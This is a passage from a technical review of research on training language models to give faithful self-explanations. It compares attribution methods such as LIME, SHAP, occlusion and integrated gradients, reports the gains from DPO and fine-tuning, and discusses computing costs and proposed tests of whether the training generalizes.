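CC-SHAP takes four minutes per explanation, which is too slow to produce training data. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) replaced SHAP with two faster methods and scored 428,000 explanations of about 85,000 answers. CC-SHAP would have taken more than three years to score that many. One method was LIME with 500 altered copies of the text. The other was integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input moves in small steps from a blank to the real text.

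Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from four multiple-choice collections. For each question, the model gave one answer and five explanations. With LIME, that requires six attributions and 3,000 altered copies per question, or about 129 million copies in total.

Admoni and colleagues also replaced cosine similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words' scores, because cosine similarity hardly distinguished the five explanations of an answer. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the LIME-based correlations for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Correlations were about the same for right and wrong answers.

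These low correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how much noise lowers them. Two LIME runs on the same answer with different random copies would not produce identical rankings, and the agreement between them would show roughly how high an explanation could score. Noise also widens the gap between the best and worst of five explanations, because the best one scores highest partly by luck.

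### Training on the best and worst explanations

Admoni and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring explanations of each answer. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other. The table shows the average rank correlation under LIME on held-out questions.

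| Model and questions | Before training | Trained model explains the original model's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy science | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

The gains are real but small, though some look large because Admoni and colleagues mostly report them as percentages. They report that the worst explanations of easy science questions improved by 93%, but the score rose only from −0.019 to 0.018. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5%, and three annotators found the explanations about as plausible as before.

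The middle column of results matters most to a company that wants to explain a model already in use. There, the explanations alone raised the smaller model's score on common-sense questions by only 0.002, so most of its gain in the last column must come from a change in how it answers. In a check on Qwen 2.5 7B, the worst explanations improved by less than 0.001 and the median score fell from 0.242 to 0.232, although the paper presents this as the same pattern.

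Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations worsened results, lowering the larger Llama's average on common-sense questions from 0.182 to 0.107. The model apparently needed bad examples to contrast with the good ones.

### LIME and integrated gradients choose different winners

The improvement carried over to two new sets of questions, where the average correlation rose by 10% to 14% when the trained model both answered and explained. But models trained with integrated gradients showed almost no gain when Admoni and colleagues graded them with LIME, a different attribution method. On easy science questions, for example, the larger model's score was 0.137 before training and 0.135 after.

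LIME and integrated gradients also disagreed about which explanations were good. They picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would, on average, agree equally often on both measures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. On this evidence, knowing which explanation LIME ranks highest doesn't help predict which one integrated gradients will rank highest.

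Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions and that users should choose the method whose assumptions suit their purpose. They also argue that the training did not exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity improved even though they trained only on rank correlation. But both statistics use the same LIME scores, so an explanation that matched LIME's errors would improve both. Comparing the explanations with a second attribution method is a better test, and the gains did not hold in that comparison.

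### One-word explanations built by occlusion

Doi and colleagues used a simpler answer key, the most influential word in each text as measured by occlusion. They trained the model to name this word. They also used it to build redactions, and built counterfactuals by replacing it with a word that suggested another label.

The models were Tulu 2 7B and 13B, versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news headlines by topic. Each training run used about 50,000 constructed explanations, mixed with 10,000 of the models' original training examples to keep the models from losing other skills.

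Doi and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the change it proposes alters the model's label. Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and form. The table gives the results for tweets.

| Form of explanation | 7B, before → after | 13B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One important word | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.255 |
| Redaction of one word | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.110 → 0.204 |
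| Counterfactual with one edit | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.303 → 0.595 |

Often no single word can change the label, so a score of 0.300 is better than it looks. With two labels, occlusion gives the highest possible score for a one-word list, as it does for the flip rate on film reviews. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, the words it picked changed the label in 34% of cases for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model. The trained models therefore reached more than four fifths of the maximum, compared with less than half before training. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead barely improved the one-word lists.

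Models trained only to name an important word also became better at writing redactions and counterfactuals, even though a counterfactual has to support the opposite label. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After learning to name important words in tweets, the 13B model gained 0.07 on sentence pairs and 0.04 on headlines, but training on redactions or counterfactuals did not reliably help with other tasks.

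Doi and colleagues consider whether the models had just learned tricks that suit the test. They point out that the model trained on tweets named words like "not" and "hate" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so it was not applying a fixed vocabulary. But a model could do this by picking whichever word best indicates the topic or the sentiment, without any knowledge of its own behaviour. Training a different model on the same labels would help show whether the model was doing that or using knowledge of its own behaviour.

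### Predicting an answer without the hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B as explainers of Qwen3-8B's answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint such as "The answer is B". They then trained two models, a copy of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 12,642 cases to state whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer and what the new answer would be. They repeated the experiment with Llama as the model to be explained, using a less suggestive hint.

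| Model being explained | Explained by its own trained copy | Explained by the other trained model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each figure is the share of 1,395 new cases in which the explainer got both parts right. Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. Removing the hint changed the untrained Qwen's answer in two thirds of cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%.

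A copy of Qwen could reach 83.4% without observing how the original used the hint, by working out how it would answer with no hint and reporting that answer. The copy has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the original, so its answer would usually match the original's, while Llama's would match less often. This self-knowledge is useful, but it is about how the model would answer without the hint, not what happened when it answered with it.

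The training also leaves the original model unchanged, so the explanations come from a slightly different model. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain existing models without altering them.

As with CREDIT, the training is not worthwhile for checking a single hint, because deleting the hint and rerunning the original also takes one call and is always right.

### Errors that training passes on

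Training a language model to match an attribution method's scores may teach it the method's mistakes. In the "great or superb" model, occlusion gives both words a score of 0, so a language model that followed the same rule and was trained on occlusion scores would learn to report that neither word mattered. If it were trained on Shapley values, it would learn to report that each word deserved half the credit, whether the rule required one of the words or both.

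Training a model to match LIME scores also means that its self-explanations can no longer be used to find faults in LIME. Before this training, agreement between the two is some evidence that both are right, because they are produced in different ways. Afterwards, agreement mainly shows that the training worked, since the training rewarded it. An auditor who wants an independent check would need a method that wasn't used in the training.

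The objection is weaker against random errors than against systematic ones. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside the network, using descriptions from an automated procedure as training targets. They scored descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict where a feature was active. On new features, the trained model scored 45.1 and the automated descriptions 43.3. The researchers examined 100 of the trained model's apparent failures and traced over 40% to faulty automated descriptions. A model can average out random errors because they have no consistent pattern, but occlusion's failure to detect the influence of words that duplicate each other recurs in every such text, so training does not average it out.

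The force of this objection also depends on what the explanation claims. "Without the hint, I would have answered C" is a claim about the model's behaviour, and running the model without the hint shows whether it is true. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use labels of this kind, which have little method error to pass on. Deleting the hint cannot establish the stronger claim that "the hint was the main reason for my answer". The objection therefore applies most to training on LIME or SHAP scores as if they measured reasons in general.

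### The price of one call

Training on attributions could still be useful because explanations could then take far fewer model calls. Permutation SHAP needs about 440 calls to explain one loan, while a model that had learned to write similar scores could give them in a single reply, including to users who have no software for computing attributions.

As with CREDIT, the labels have to be computed before training. Finding the most important word in a 13-word tweet by occlusion takes 14 model calls, so labelling 50,000 tweets takes 700,000. Each later explanation saves 13 calls, so the savings exceed the calls used for labelling after about 54,000 more tweets, not counting the fine-tuning. The break-even point is close to the number of labelled cases whatever the method, so training suits services that explain many similar decisions.

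The labels can also become outdated, because they describe the model at the time they were computed and later training can change its decisions. Cheah and colleagues computed their labels once, from the original model, and warn that some may have become wrong during training. Part of the gain they measured could even come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. Recomputing the labels as the model changes would fix this, but would cancel much of the saving in compute.

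Li and colleagues recommend checking trained explanations with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high. They do not propose replacing attributions with trained explanations. An analyst could run SHAP on a random 1% of loans, which would take an average of 4.4 calls per loan across all loans instead of 440. The analyst could then estimate how often the trained explanations were wrong, but would not know which of the unchecked ones were.

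### What would show that the training generalizes

A model can do well on new examples of the training task by learning which words usually matter in tweets, so testing it on kinds of input absent from training would give better evidence of faithfulness. Results from such tests are modest so far. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on inserted words and tested it on users' hints, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.178, compared with 0.664 after training on hints. Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from hints to inserted words.

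They also found that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. After supervised training, the models could often answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision, but their written explanations still didn't mention the word's influence. A test of generalization should therefore include the explanations that users will read, not just answers to the training question.

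Cases in which attribution methods disagree would be especially informative. Researchers could take a model trained to explain itself using only occlusion scores, plant a rule such as "great or superb" in it, and ask for its reasons on a text that contains both words. Occlusion would give each word a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other to trigger the rule. If the model reported that neither word mattered, it would have learned to imitate occlusion, but if it reported that either was enough, it would have learned more than the scores contained.

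Researchers could further test the explanations by planting new decision weights after the explanation training. They would train the model only on choices that reflect new random preferences, with no examples of correct explanations. Its explanations should then change to match the new preferences, while a model with the same explanation training but without those preferences should do no better than chance at stating them. Passing this test would show that the explanations follow the model's current behaviour, because the model could not get the new weights from common sense or the old attribution scores.
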